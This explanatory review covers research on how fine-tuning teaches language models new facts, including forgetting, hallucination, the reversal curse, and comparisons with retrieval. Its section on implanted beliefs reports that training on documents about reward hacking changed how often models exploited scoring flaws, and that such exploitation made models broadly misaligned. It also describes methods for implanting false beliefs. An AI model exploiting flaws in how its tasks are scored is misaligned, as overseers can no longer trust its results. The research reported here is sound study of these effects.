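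When the model learns many new facts, the pushes toward different countries partly cancel and leave a random disturbance. Its typical size grows with η√(S/d), where d is the length of the keys and S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones. The model forgets the old fact if the disturbance exceeds the lead its answer had over the runner-up. The theory also predicts that facts with smaller leads will be forgotten first, which fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown questions.

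Kaplan and colleagues say that the theory is qualitative and predicts only which conditions will cause more forgetting than others. The derivation assumes that keys stay fixed during training, but the researchers found that keys drift. It also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but their experiments reused the same countries. Even the theory's ranking holds only between sets of the same size, at least when the similarities in the table above are used as the overlaps. A million identifiers with an average overlap of 0.45 give an S of at least 202,500, whereas 10,000 city-like names can't give more than 10,000. The theory therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the city-like names. Much of the 0.45 is probably similarity that any two pieces of text share in a model, which may have little to do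 with retrieving a country.

A second difficulty is that, as Dang and colleagues found, training on unknown birth years damaged recall of other people's birth years but hardly affected recall of their death years. If keys represented only the person, recall of both would be damaged equally. The key must therefore also represent the question, which is plausible because the model reads the whole question before answering.

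### Two ways to keep the old facts

If overlap is the problem, a developer could try to keep the new facts from changing the model's other answers. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation. They first trained the model for one epoch on Known facts to teach it the question format, and kept a frozen copy as the teacher. They then trained the model on the full mixture, adding a penalty to the ordinary loss when its output probabilities on the training text differed from the teacher's. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, and its accuracy on held-out known facts ended only about 2 points below its peak.

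Their other remedy was to train only part of the network. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Earlier research had linked the feed-forward layers to stored facts.

| Method, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | New facts learned | Held-out known facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
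| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| LoRA adapter, the better of two sizes | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, Known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model hardly learned any new ones. It did learn the format, so this is a sensible choice for a developer who wants to change only how a model answers. When Kaplan and colleagues trained smaller parts of the feed-forward layers, the model learned some of the new facts and forgot a correspondingly smaller share of the old ones. Their table for the small model shows that training all the attention layers protects old facts, but they contradict this in an appendix on the larger models, where they describe it as insufficient and recommend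 training only a single component of attention.

A LoRA adapter and a direct penalty on changing the weights both did somewhat better than ordinary fine-tuning but much worse than self-distillation. According to the theory, the weight penalty did worse because it limits how far the weights move whether or not a movement disturbs Milan, while self-distillation restrains the scores of competing answers, where the damage appears. In a follow-up test that supports this explanation, applying the self-distillation penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary, worked about as well as applying it to all of them. Applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect.

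The remedies also reduced forgetting when models were trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an instruction dataset in which facts are incidental. Under standard training, accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak. It fell 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training, a difference of about two questions on the 229-question test. A judge model rated the self-distilled model's responses above the reference responses 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the standard model and 47.2% for the attention-only one.

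These results weaken the claim that a model can't learn new facts without hallucinating. The model learned a million facts about random identifiers with almost no loss of accuracy on old facts, and thousands of facts about real things with a loss of about 2 points. The amount of hallucination depends on the training method and on what the new facts resemble. A developer who fine-tunes in the usual way on facts about real people and places will still see most of it. Self-distillation also does some damage to less secure knowledge, since MaybeKnown accuracy fell from 64% to about 58%. "Hallucination" here has the narrow sense that Gekhman and colleagues gave it, whereas people more often use the word for made-up answers about things the model never knew.

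### Hidden facts and erased ones

A model that puts Milan in Greece may still have the right answer in its weights. Kaplan and colleagues allow that some of the forgetting they measured may be a failure of recall. Dang and colleagues found that finishing the training with some Known facts brought back accuracy on facts that were not in the training data, which also suggests that the model had not lost them.

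In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two groups of invented people until it could recall all their biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people only. When the new people's answers overlapped with those of both old groups, accuracy on both groups fell slowly and steadily. When the new answers overlapped with only one group's, accuracy on the other group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those people, and then slowly declined.

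They explain this with an associative memory much like the one above, in which all keys have some part in common. Early in training, every new fact pushes the model toward the same set of new answers, and this shifts the representations of all the old facts together through the common part of their keys. The new answers then score higher than the correct ones for old facts whose answers lie outside that set, although the old facts remain as distinct from one another as before. The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales each representation to a fixed length, so a large common shift leaves little room for what is particular to each fact. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift interferes with answering questions about them, so further training reduces it and the model can recall the old facts again. Meanwhile, changes specific to individual facts accumulate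 and cause the lasting loss.

Palit and colleagues tested this with two interventions. They prevented the collapse in their own model by subtracting the common shift, and they restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing a single direction from each weight update.

In their experiments on invented places, Kaplan and colleagues also replaced the real countries used as answers with invented ones or random labels. Whatever the answers were, training on a million city-like names lowered performance on old facts by 38 to 41 points, while training on identifiers lowered it by about 4. They concluded that the answers play little role. The experiments by Palit and colleagues qualify that conclusion, because whether the old facts collapsed or slowly eroded depended on where the new answers lay.

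Kaplan and colleagues found that the similarities between the model's representations of known places changed by about 0.07 on average under ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 0.02 under self-distillation. These similarities would have stayed the same if the representations had only shifted together. The representations therefore also moved relative to one another, so part of the loss was probably lasting.

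### Random keys and a leaking color

Learning new facts can damage old ones even when the two don't resemble each other. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), who also used invented biographies in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damages a model's knowledge of old ones, while its attention patterns remain stable. This agrees with the table above, where training the feed-forward layers alone caused the full loss. They also reproduced the effect in a toy feed-forward memory with random keys, where new people resembled old ones only by chance. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data only partly reduced the damage.

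The overlap theory can explain this too. Two random keys of length d have an average squared overlap of 1/d. With keys of length 1,000, a million random new facts add up to the same S as a thousand facts whose keys exactly match the old one. Running out of room in this kind of memory is therefore a form of interference, caused by many small overlaps adding up. The capacity and interference explanations are closer than the experiment on invented places suggests, and the more similar the keys are, the fewer new facts it takes to cause errors.

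They also found that a model learns in three phases. Before it acquires facts about individuals, its performance plateaus for a long time while it forms the attention circuits that recall requires. It starts making confident errors about people it has never seen at the same time as it learns facts about the people in its training data. A developer therefore can't assume that a fine-tuned model learned to make things up from its fine-tuning data.

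Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, tested how learning a single new text affects a model. They wrote 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords for a color, place, job or food, and trained a model on one text at a time alongside ordinary data. One text stated that joy is most often associated with the color vermilion. After training on it, the model also gave "vermilion" as the color of polluted water, sand and human skin. To measure this leakage, they divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, and averaged this ratio over unrelated sentences on the same theme. Three presentations of a text, spaced among other training data, were enough to produce a clear effect.

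The word leaked strongly into other sentences about colors and only weakly into sentences about countries or jobs, which fits the interference explanation. But the best predictor of leakage was the keyword's probability in its own text before training. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand leaked, and those above it leaked little. Key overlap doesn't explain this pattern, which concerns the answer. The size of a single update doesn't explain it either, because it depends on 1 minus the answer's probability, which is almost the same for a probability of one in a thousand as for one in a hundred thousand. An improbable word might leak more because the model needs more updates to learn it. Sun and colleagues tested a version of this idea and found that leakage rose along with memorization in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. They say they still don't understand the mechanism.

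Two methods reduced leakage. One was to rewrite the text so that it led up to the surprising word in smaller steps, which cut median leakage by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about half in the other two models. The other was to discard the largest 8% of the changes to the weights. In PaLM 2 this cut leakage by 96%, and the model still remembered the text. This second result is strange because developers who discard some weight changes normally keep the largest ones, and because the overlap theory doesn't predict it.

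### Questions the model never knew

Interference can damage only facts the model has already learned, so it does little to explain why a model invents a biography for someone it has learned nothing about. Kaplan and colleagues did not test such cases, because all their held-out questions covered facts the model had at least partly learned. Good evidence supports the habit explanation for these cases.

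Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model fine-tuned on questions it has no knowledge about can't easily connect them to their answers, but can still lower its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. Its best option is a single "blind guess", the distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar examples. They predicted that the model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

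Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In the first model's training set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, half were B and half were C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

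In a second test, on trivia questions, Kang and colleagues changed the training answers for unfamiliar questions to "I don't know". The model then gave that response more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" answers placed at random, gave it about as often to familiar questions as to unfamiliar ones. The first model had therefore learned when to decline from the pairing of that response with unfamiliar questions. Rewards in reinforcement learning also affected how the model handled unfamiliar questions. When a right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3, the model guessed if declining also scored −3, and declined if declining scored 0.

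Becker and colleagues trained a model only on claims it could recall, and the resulting refusals suggest that the same holds for longer answers. On a more varied test, however, the model also declined some questions about well-known subjects. Becker and colleagues also tried an existing method, FLAME, which has the base model write its own training responses on the assumption that it will write only what it knows. With FLAME, 34% of the claims in the biographies were supported, compared with 36% for ordinary training, presumably because the base model's responses already contained invented claims. When they checked such responses against Wikipedia and removed the unsupported claims, the share rose to 42%.

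Interference therefore explains most of a model's errors about things it used to know, and habit explains why it readily answers questions about things it never knew. The "I don't know" labels in the PaLM experiment addressed both problems because they gave the model no new facts to store and showed it when to decline. Self-distillation addresses only interference, because its teacher is a copy of the model that has just been trained to answer every question. A developer who also wants the model to admit ignorance would have to add examples of that.

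## Can a model use a fact learned by fine-tuning, or only repeat it?

In the PaLM experiment, the model eventually answered every training question correctly, but this is weak evidence that it had learned the facts. Training can bring the loss close to zero by making "Tromsø" probable after the exact words "What is Odile Marrack's birthplace?", regardless of what the model predicts in other contexts. A person who can answer this question can also answer it when it is reworded, or think of Marrack when asked for an artist from Tromsø. A language model can have one of these abilities without the others, so researchers test them separately.

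| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Trained question | What is Odile Marrack's birthplace? |
| Reworded question | In which town was Odile Marrack born? |
| Reversed relation | Which of the gallery's artists was born in Tromsø? |
| Combination with another fact | In which country was Odile Marrack born? |
| Task that doesn't mention the fact | Suggest museums that might host a Marrack exhibition. |

### Reworded questions on commercial services

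In 2024, models from commercial fine-tuning services often failed as early as the second row. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested three models from OpenAI and two from Google, all long since superseded. They trained the models on short questions and answers about news from September 2024, invented people, renamed functions in a programming library, and changed medical guidelines. Each model went through the questions up to 30 times. The table gives the OpenAI models' best scores.

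| Facts | Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Trained question | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| News | Reworded | 98% | 66% | 56% |
| Invented people | Trained question | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| Invented people | Reworded | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| Renamed functions | Trained question | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Renamed functions | Writing code | 18% | 6% | 6% |
| Medical guidelines | Trained question | 96% | 60% | 72% |
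| Medical guidelines | Advising on a patient | 54% | 36% | 30% |

GPT-4o learned that the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on September 8, 2024, was 103 degrees. When the question was worded differently, it answered 93. When the wording stayed the same but the date was moved to 2025, which was still in the future, it answered 103. Models should have declined to answer such questions, but none did so more than 10% of the time.

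Training on the invented people's details hardly helped models make simple inferences from them. For example, after the models had learned people's weights, Wu and colleagues asked whether a person weighed more than 150 pounds, or more than someone else. Scores rose or fell by less than ten points.

Facts that replaced older ones were even harder to apply. GPT-4o could state that the function chi2 had been renamed chi_squared, but when asked to write code, it called chi2_stat, which was neither the old name nor the new one. It also learned that routine vaccination against the virus RSV now started at 75 for healthy adults, but then recommended the vaccine to a healthy 72-year-old, citing the old threshold of 60.

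The smallest of the newer models did best, and Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller models memorize more easily. But OpenAI didn't disclose how it fine-tuned each model, so the difference may come from the fine-tuning method instead. GPT-4o mini also scored 98% on reworded news questions, so a gap this large is not inevitable.

### The reversal curse

A reworded fact still goes from the person to the birthplace. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the opposite direction. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", then asked who directed "A Journey Through Time".

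One group of 30 facts always put the name first, and another group always put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. When the description came first in training, the largest model named the right person for 96.7% of new prompts that also started with the description, but gave the right description for 0.1% of prompts that started with the name. When the name came first in training, it scored 50.0% on prompts that started with the name and zero on prompts that started with the description. In the latter case, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

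Berglund and colleagues tried larger models, another model family, more data, question-and-answer formats, and extra examples that stated other facts in both orders. None of these helped the models reverse facts learned by fine-tuning. The models could easily reverse a fact stated in the input, so they were capable of the necessary logic.

The associative memory in the previous section suggests why this happens. Learning Marrack's birthplace adds a term that pairs her key with the answer vector for Tromsø. A question that starts from Tromsø has a different key, so the new term barely affects its scores. The model would need a second term that pairs a key for Tromsø with an answer vector for Marrack, and it gets one only by training on text in which Tromsø comes before Marrack.

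The reversal curse also seems to depend on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model pretrained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored zero. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases in their original word order. Performance on reversal tasks improved greatly.

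Models pretrained on most of the web still struggle to reverse facts, because rare facts tend to appear in one order. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. GPT-4 may have been trained to withhold information about private people, but Berglund and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama models that had only been pretrained.

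### The same facts in the input

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts with putting all or a large part of the set in the model's input. They then scored the model on which of several possible answers it assigned the highest probability.

On the celebrity data from the reversal curse experiments, the model was right almost every time when the facts were in its input, but almost never when it had been fine-tuned on them instead. The fine-tuned model scored below chance, which was about 25%, because it always chose names it had been trained to give as answers to other descriptions.

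The gap was smaller on other material. One dataset described a hierarchy of 110 categories modeled on real animals and objects but given nonsense names, so "Gruds are a type of abmes" stood for "dogs are a type of mammals". With fine-tuning alone, the model answered reversed questions about these categories better than chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts gave the model another way to infer the answer. A model trained on "birds include eagles" might still work out that eagles are birds if it has also learned that eagles have wings. Isolated facts like those about Daphne Barrington give no such help, so the reversal curse may be milder for connected facts. However, when the training data gave only a category's parent, the model did poorly on questions about that category's other properties, and putting the facts in the input barely helped.

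To improve the training data, the researchers also had a model read it and write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, then fine-tuned on these as well. Fine-tuning then came close to the results with facts in the input, and often exceeded them. The added text contained only what already followed from the original facts, but it stated those conclusions explicitly, so the training loss included them. The study used one model and mostly nonsense words, which can make reasoning over the input harder, so the size of the gap between fine-tuning and putting facts in the input may be different for ordinary facts.

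### Is a fact different from a style?

These failures seem to support the old advice to fine-tune for style and not for facts. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) first reproduced this contrast. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to write in ten tones, such as sarcastic or melancholic, and another model matched the responses to the right tones 96.3% of the time. They also fine-tuned Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after which it correctly answered 11% of questions about the articles.

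They argue, though, that there is no sharp line between teaching a style and teaching a fact. Writing in British English is much like writing as if one were British, which is close to writing as an athlete who plays for England, or as someone who knows that England won the World Cup. The two experiments also differed in other ways. A tone takes only about five bits to specify, and its training examples looked like the test, whereas the Wikipedia experiment taught hundreds of facts through articles and tested them through questions.

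To separate these factors, Zhao and colleagues trained nearly 700 models and gave each one six kinds of test, for about 4,000 experiments. They kept the training text at roughly 10,000 characters per fact and used only test questions that the model could answer correctly in all five attempts when the information was in its input.

The format of the training text mattered a great deal. Questions and answers worked best on nearly every test, and encyclopedia-style articles were among the worst formats. Models trained on questions and answers were better even at filling in blanks in articles than models trained on articles. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* similarly found that models retained 48% of facts learned through tasks such as question answering, compared with 17% through translation and 20% through converting text into a structured data format.

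Accuracy was also higher when the test resembled the training data. Numbers were harder to learn than other facts, and the errors were usually plausible, such as 912 donors instead of 578. As the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, accuracy fell roughly as a power law, although the training text and the number of passes grew too. Accuracy did not differ significantly between facts about real things, invented things and the model's own persona.

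The last factor was whether the test required reasoning. One training example asked how many members of parliament a diplomat might realistically meet in four years, and the answer drew on the fact that an invented commissioner had met 107. Training on such examples helped with similar questions more than training on plain questions and answers did, but scores on reasoning tests stayed low in every format.

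The old advice holds up as a rough guide because a company's manuals usually contain many facts, many of them numbers, in the form of documents, and its staff will want the model to reason with them. But facts are not inherently unteachable. In the best cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro got more than 90% of its test questions right after learning 20 facts. In *FineTuneBench*, by contrast, Gemini models correctly answered at most 6% of their own training questions about new facts. That failure probably had more to do with Google's fine-tuning service or its default settings than with the models.

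### Facts in the wrong layer

*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) looked inside models to find out why reasoning with memorized facts is so hard. The study used six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and facts from a biomedical database and an academic one. Before training, the models could answer only 4–6% of the questions.

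One pair of training questions asked which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The test asked which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo. To answer directly, the model must recall IGFBP3 internally and use it to look up the drug. After training on 1,000 facts at once, the models recalled 97–100% of them but answered only 5–18% of two-step questions like this one. Larger models did little better. The models scored much higher, 77–98%, on questions that asked what two subjects had in common, because the answer was often one they had already learned to give for each subject.

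Dai and colleagues suspected that the models had stored the facts in layers where later steps of the computation couldn't use them. To test this, they ran the model on a two-step question and copied the list of numbers that represented "embryo" in one layer. They then ran the same question again with those numbers pasted into a different layer, a method they call self-patching. This adds no outside information, so if the model now answers correctly, it must already have held something useful in the wrong layer.

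The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published scores, show how much of the gap between recalling facts and answering two-step questions disappeared with patching.

| Model | Facts recalled, biomedical | Two-step questions | With patching | Gap closed, biomedical | Gap closed, academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% | 39% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 54.2% | 48% | 25% |
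| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 31.6% | 24% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.3% | 12.6% | 40.4% | 32% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% | 34% | 17% |

These are best-case figures. The researchers tried every pair of layers and counted a question as recovered if any pair worked, so with hundreds of pairs, some could have worked by chance. As a control, pasting in numbers from an unrelated question raised the Qwen models' scores by only about 7 points, compared with 36 to 43 for the real patch. But the control tried far fewer combinations, so it doesn't fully measure the effect of chance. Varying the position of the patch gives better evidence. On questions that Qwen 2.5 7B had failed, patching the subject's tokens gave a score of 64%, and patching a random token gave 14%.

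The most useful patches moved numbers from early or late layers into the middle ones, where the model appears to combine facts. Ordinary training sometimes spreads a fact into the middle layers without patching. Models trained with a LoRA adapter on the facts for one question at a time memorized them after about 10 passes. About a third of the two-step questions became answerable, typically about five passes later. In the other cases, the spread stalled. Once a model gives the trained answer with near certainty, the loss is almost zero, so further training changes very little.

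Dai and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss:

loss = loss on the answer + λ × (squared distance between the subject's middle-layer and late-layer numbers ÷ squared length of the late-layer numbers)

This pulls the middle layer's representation of the subject toward the late layer's, even after the model has memorized the answer. With λ set to 1, accuracy on two-step questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and from 13.2% to 15.7% for the Llama of the same size. The gains fit the explanation, but both models still got more than four fifths of the questions wrong.

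Asking the model to write out its steps also helped, raising the 7-billion-parameter Qwen from 12.4% to 39.0%, not very far below the best case for patching. The smallest Qwen rose only from 7.8% to 13.2%. Writing down "IGFBP3" turns a two-step question into two questions like those in training. Larger models that routinely reason in writing may therefore have less of this problem, although Dai and colleagues didn't test any.

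### Implanted beliefs

All these experiments trained on fairly little text about each fact. Another line of research uses far more, and its models often do act on what they have learned. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a developer chooses a claim, and a language model writes thousands of documents set in a world where it is true. Training then computes the loss on the documents' text, so despite its name the method is closer to synthetic continued pretraining than to SFT. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's supposed tendency to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). The documents contained no demonstrations of this behavior, but training on them could increase or decrease how often a model did it.

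Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of how deeply models hold such beliefs, reported in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents total about 20 million tokens per claim, about 8,000 times the training text per fact in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, though each claim here was a story several paragraphs long.

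One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers first tested whether the model used this claim in other tasks by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. They then tested whether the model would still support the claim when challenged. They told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that made the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Finally, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity, and checked how the probes classified the implanted claim.

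Most of the claims passed most of these tests. Stating a claim persuasively in the prompt also made the model use it in other tasks, but the model abandoned the claim when challenged. Directly editing specific weights worked poorly throughout.

With 40,000 documents in each case, paraphrases of the story worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions about the claim, but much worse when the model had to apply the claim elsewhere. A developer who tests only direct questions would miss this difference.

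Fine-tuning instilled plausible claims more reliably than implausible ones. Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims into events after the model's training data ended, false but believable earlier events, subtle technical errors, and what they called egregious falsehoods. Fine-tuning often failed to instill the egregious falsehoods. A model fine-tuned on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probability the model gave a claim before fine-tuning predicted success fairly well, with an R² near 0.6 on most tests.

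A stricter probe also detected many of the false claims that had passed the behavioral tests. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and looked for any single direction in its activity that separated the false ones from true statements. The probe detected all the false claims except those about recent events and three of five about earlier events. This doesn't prove that the model treated the detected claims as false, because the probe may have responded to features of the synthetic documents, such as their frequent expressions of surprise. The result for recent events is also less impressive because the model often treated those false claims as plausible before fine-tuning.

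Later studies report more cases of models failing to use what they learned. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models trained on about 10 million tokens per belief reliably stated the belief when asked but often didn't act on it in other tasks. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnosis changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions, but not their behavior on other tasks.

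Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether an implanted belief would affect what a model learned later. Models that learn to exploit flaws in scoring can become misaligned in other ways too. Telling a model during that training that the exploits are acceptable prevents this, so Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by training models on documents beforehand. The models came to describe the exploits favorably, but later training still made them strongly misaligned. Jose and Stastny found that documents could predictably steer later learning when they added a new association, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override an existing one. Odile Marrack's birthplace would be a new association, whereas a renamed function or a revised vaccination age has to override an existing one.

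## When does looking a fact up beat training it in?

Retrieval puts facts in a model's input, where the model may use them easily even if it struggles to recall or combine them from its weights. According to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), companies now use retrieval by default when a model has to answer questions about documents it wasn't trained on.

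### From a question to a passage

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical retrieval system. It first splits every document into chunks of 1,000 tokens. Neighboring chunks share 300 tokens, so a sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, or list of numbers. To score a chunk against a question, the system multiplies their vectors number by number and adds up the results.

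Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and the question about Odile Marrack's birthplace became (0.6, 0.8). A chunk of her biography at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96, while a chunk of the gallery's price list at (1, 0) would score 0.6. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The system takes the 20 chunks with the highest scores. A slower model, called a reranker, then reads each chunk together with the question and picks the best four for the language model's input.

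### The comparison of 2023

Ovadia and colleagues compared retrieval with training in three models with 7 billion parameters each. They tested the models on existing multiple-choice questions about anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory, and on 910 new questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote the new questions from Wikipedia passages, and the researchers used the same passages for training and retrieval.

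| Accuracy on current events | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.481 | 0.353 | 0.456 |
| Trained on the passages | 0.504 | 0.219 | 0.511 |
| Trained with ten paraphrases per passage | 0.588 | 0.392 | 0.566 |
| Original model with retrieval | 0.875 | 0.585 | 0.876 |

Plain training left Llama 2 scoring below the 25% expected from guessing. Training on paraphrases helped every model, and more paraphrases helped more. Synthetic continued pretraining takes this idea much further. On the five older subjects, where the models already had some knowledge, retrieval beat training in 28 of 30 comparisons, but often by only a few points. The retrieval scores are also slightly inflated because they use whichever number of retrieved chunks, from one to five, worked best on the test questions. Ovadia and colleagues found no pattern for predicting the best number.

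This study trained its models on plain passages for at most five epochs, which is continued pretraining on a very small scale. It didn't test whether supervised fine-tuning can teach facts, though people often cite it as evidence that it can't.

### Training on questions instead

Yang and colleagues compared both kinds of training with retrieval. They had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 write more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, each meant to require connecting several facts.

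| Accuracy on 2024 events | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.276 | 0.278 | 0.326 |
| Trained on plain text | 0.320 | 0.329 | 0.392 |
| Original model with retrieval | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.753 |
| SFT on questions | 0.813 | 0.832 | 0.884 |

SFT beat retrieval by 13 to 16 points, which seems to reverse the earlier result, but it's unclear how much of this gain came from knowledge. DeepSeek wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, both from the same passages, so a lot of the training questions probably contained the facts in the test. The fine-tuned models also had a special output layer for choosing among the options and thousands of training examples, whereas the models with retrieval saw three examples in their input. With that much training, a model may learn to recognize how a machine-written right answer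 differs from the wrong ones.

Two details suggest that practice mattered a lot. On an older set of general science questions, SFT raised accuracy by a similar amount, from about 0.35 to 0.8 for the two models without instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues also trained an adapter on the attention layers only, a setup that learned almost no new facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

### Imitating a model that has the document

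A better way to train on questions is to have the model imitate itself. In Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, the teacher is the original model with a document in its input. The student is the same model with a LoRA adapter and no document. Both process the same questions and answers about the document, and training reduces the difference between their predictions:

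loss = average over answer tokens of Σ p(teacher) × ln(p(teacher) ÷ p(student))

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. In the answer "Odile Marrack was born in Tromsø", including her biography in the input hardly changes the teacher's predictions until the last word, so nearly all the loss comes from "Tromsø". Ordinary SFT would also train the student to reproduce the exact wording of the rest of the sentence, which teaches it nothing about Marrack and can make it worse at what it already does well.

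Kujanpää and colleagues tested this on four collections of about 200 documents each: Amazon reviews, Wikipedia passages, newspaper articles and Reddit posts. Each collection had 30,000 training questions (about 150 per document) and 1,000 test questions. They also used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. The first column of results is an average calculated from their scores on the four collections.

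| Llama 3 8B | Four collections | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.6% | 53.0% |
| Trained on plain documents | 46.5% | – |
| SFT on questions | 80.7% | 68.9% |
| Self-distillation | 88.4% | 73.7% |
| Original model with retrieval | 89.2% | 79.5% |

Self-distillation almost matched retrieval on the four collections but trailed it on HotpotQA. With about 1,000 training questions per document, and ordinary instructions mixed in to protect the model's other abilities, it reached about 90% on the four collections, slightly better than retrieval. This version scored 37.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 38.3% for the original model and 31.9% after ordinary SFT. A small model can therefore answer questions about a few hundred short documents about as well after training on them as it can with retrieval, if the developer generates that much training data.

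Longer documents are harder to train into a model. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) used similar training on fictional patient records, research papers, stories, earnings reports and technical support notes. They trained a separate adapter for each document and loaded the right one for each question. Even so, Qwen3-8B averaged 64.5 with a LoRA adapter and 59.8 with full fine-tuning, compared with 73.6 when the document was in its input and 24.9 with no document at all. The gap was widest on earnings reports, which require exact figures. There, the model scored 49.0 with the adapter and 66.8 with the report in its input.

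A real system also has to work out which document a question is about. Rakotonirina and colleagues retrieved the chunks that best matched each support question and merged the adapters for their documents. The score fell from 57.4 with one chunk to 23.5 with three, while a single adapter trained on all the support notes scored 40.0. A method called Cartridges did much better. It trains and stores a compressed version of the internal numbers a model computes while reading a document, then loads it as if the model had just read the document. With several documents, Cartridges worked about as well as ordinary retrieval, though they somewhat reduced the model's coding ability.

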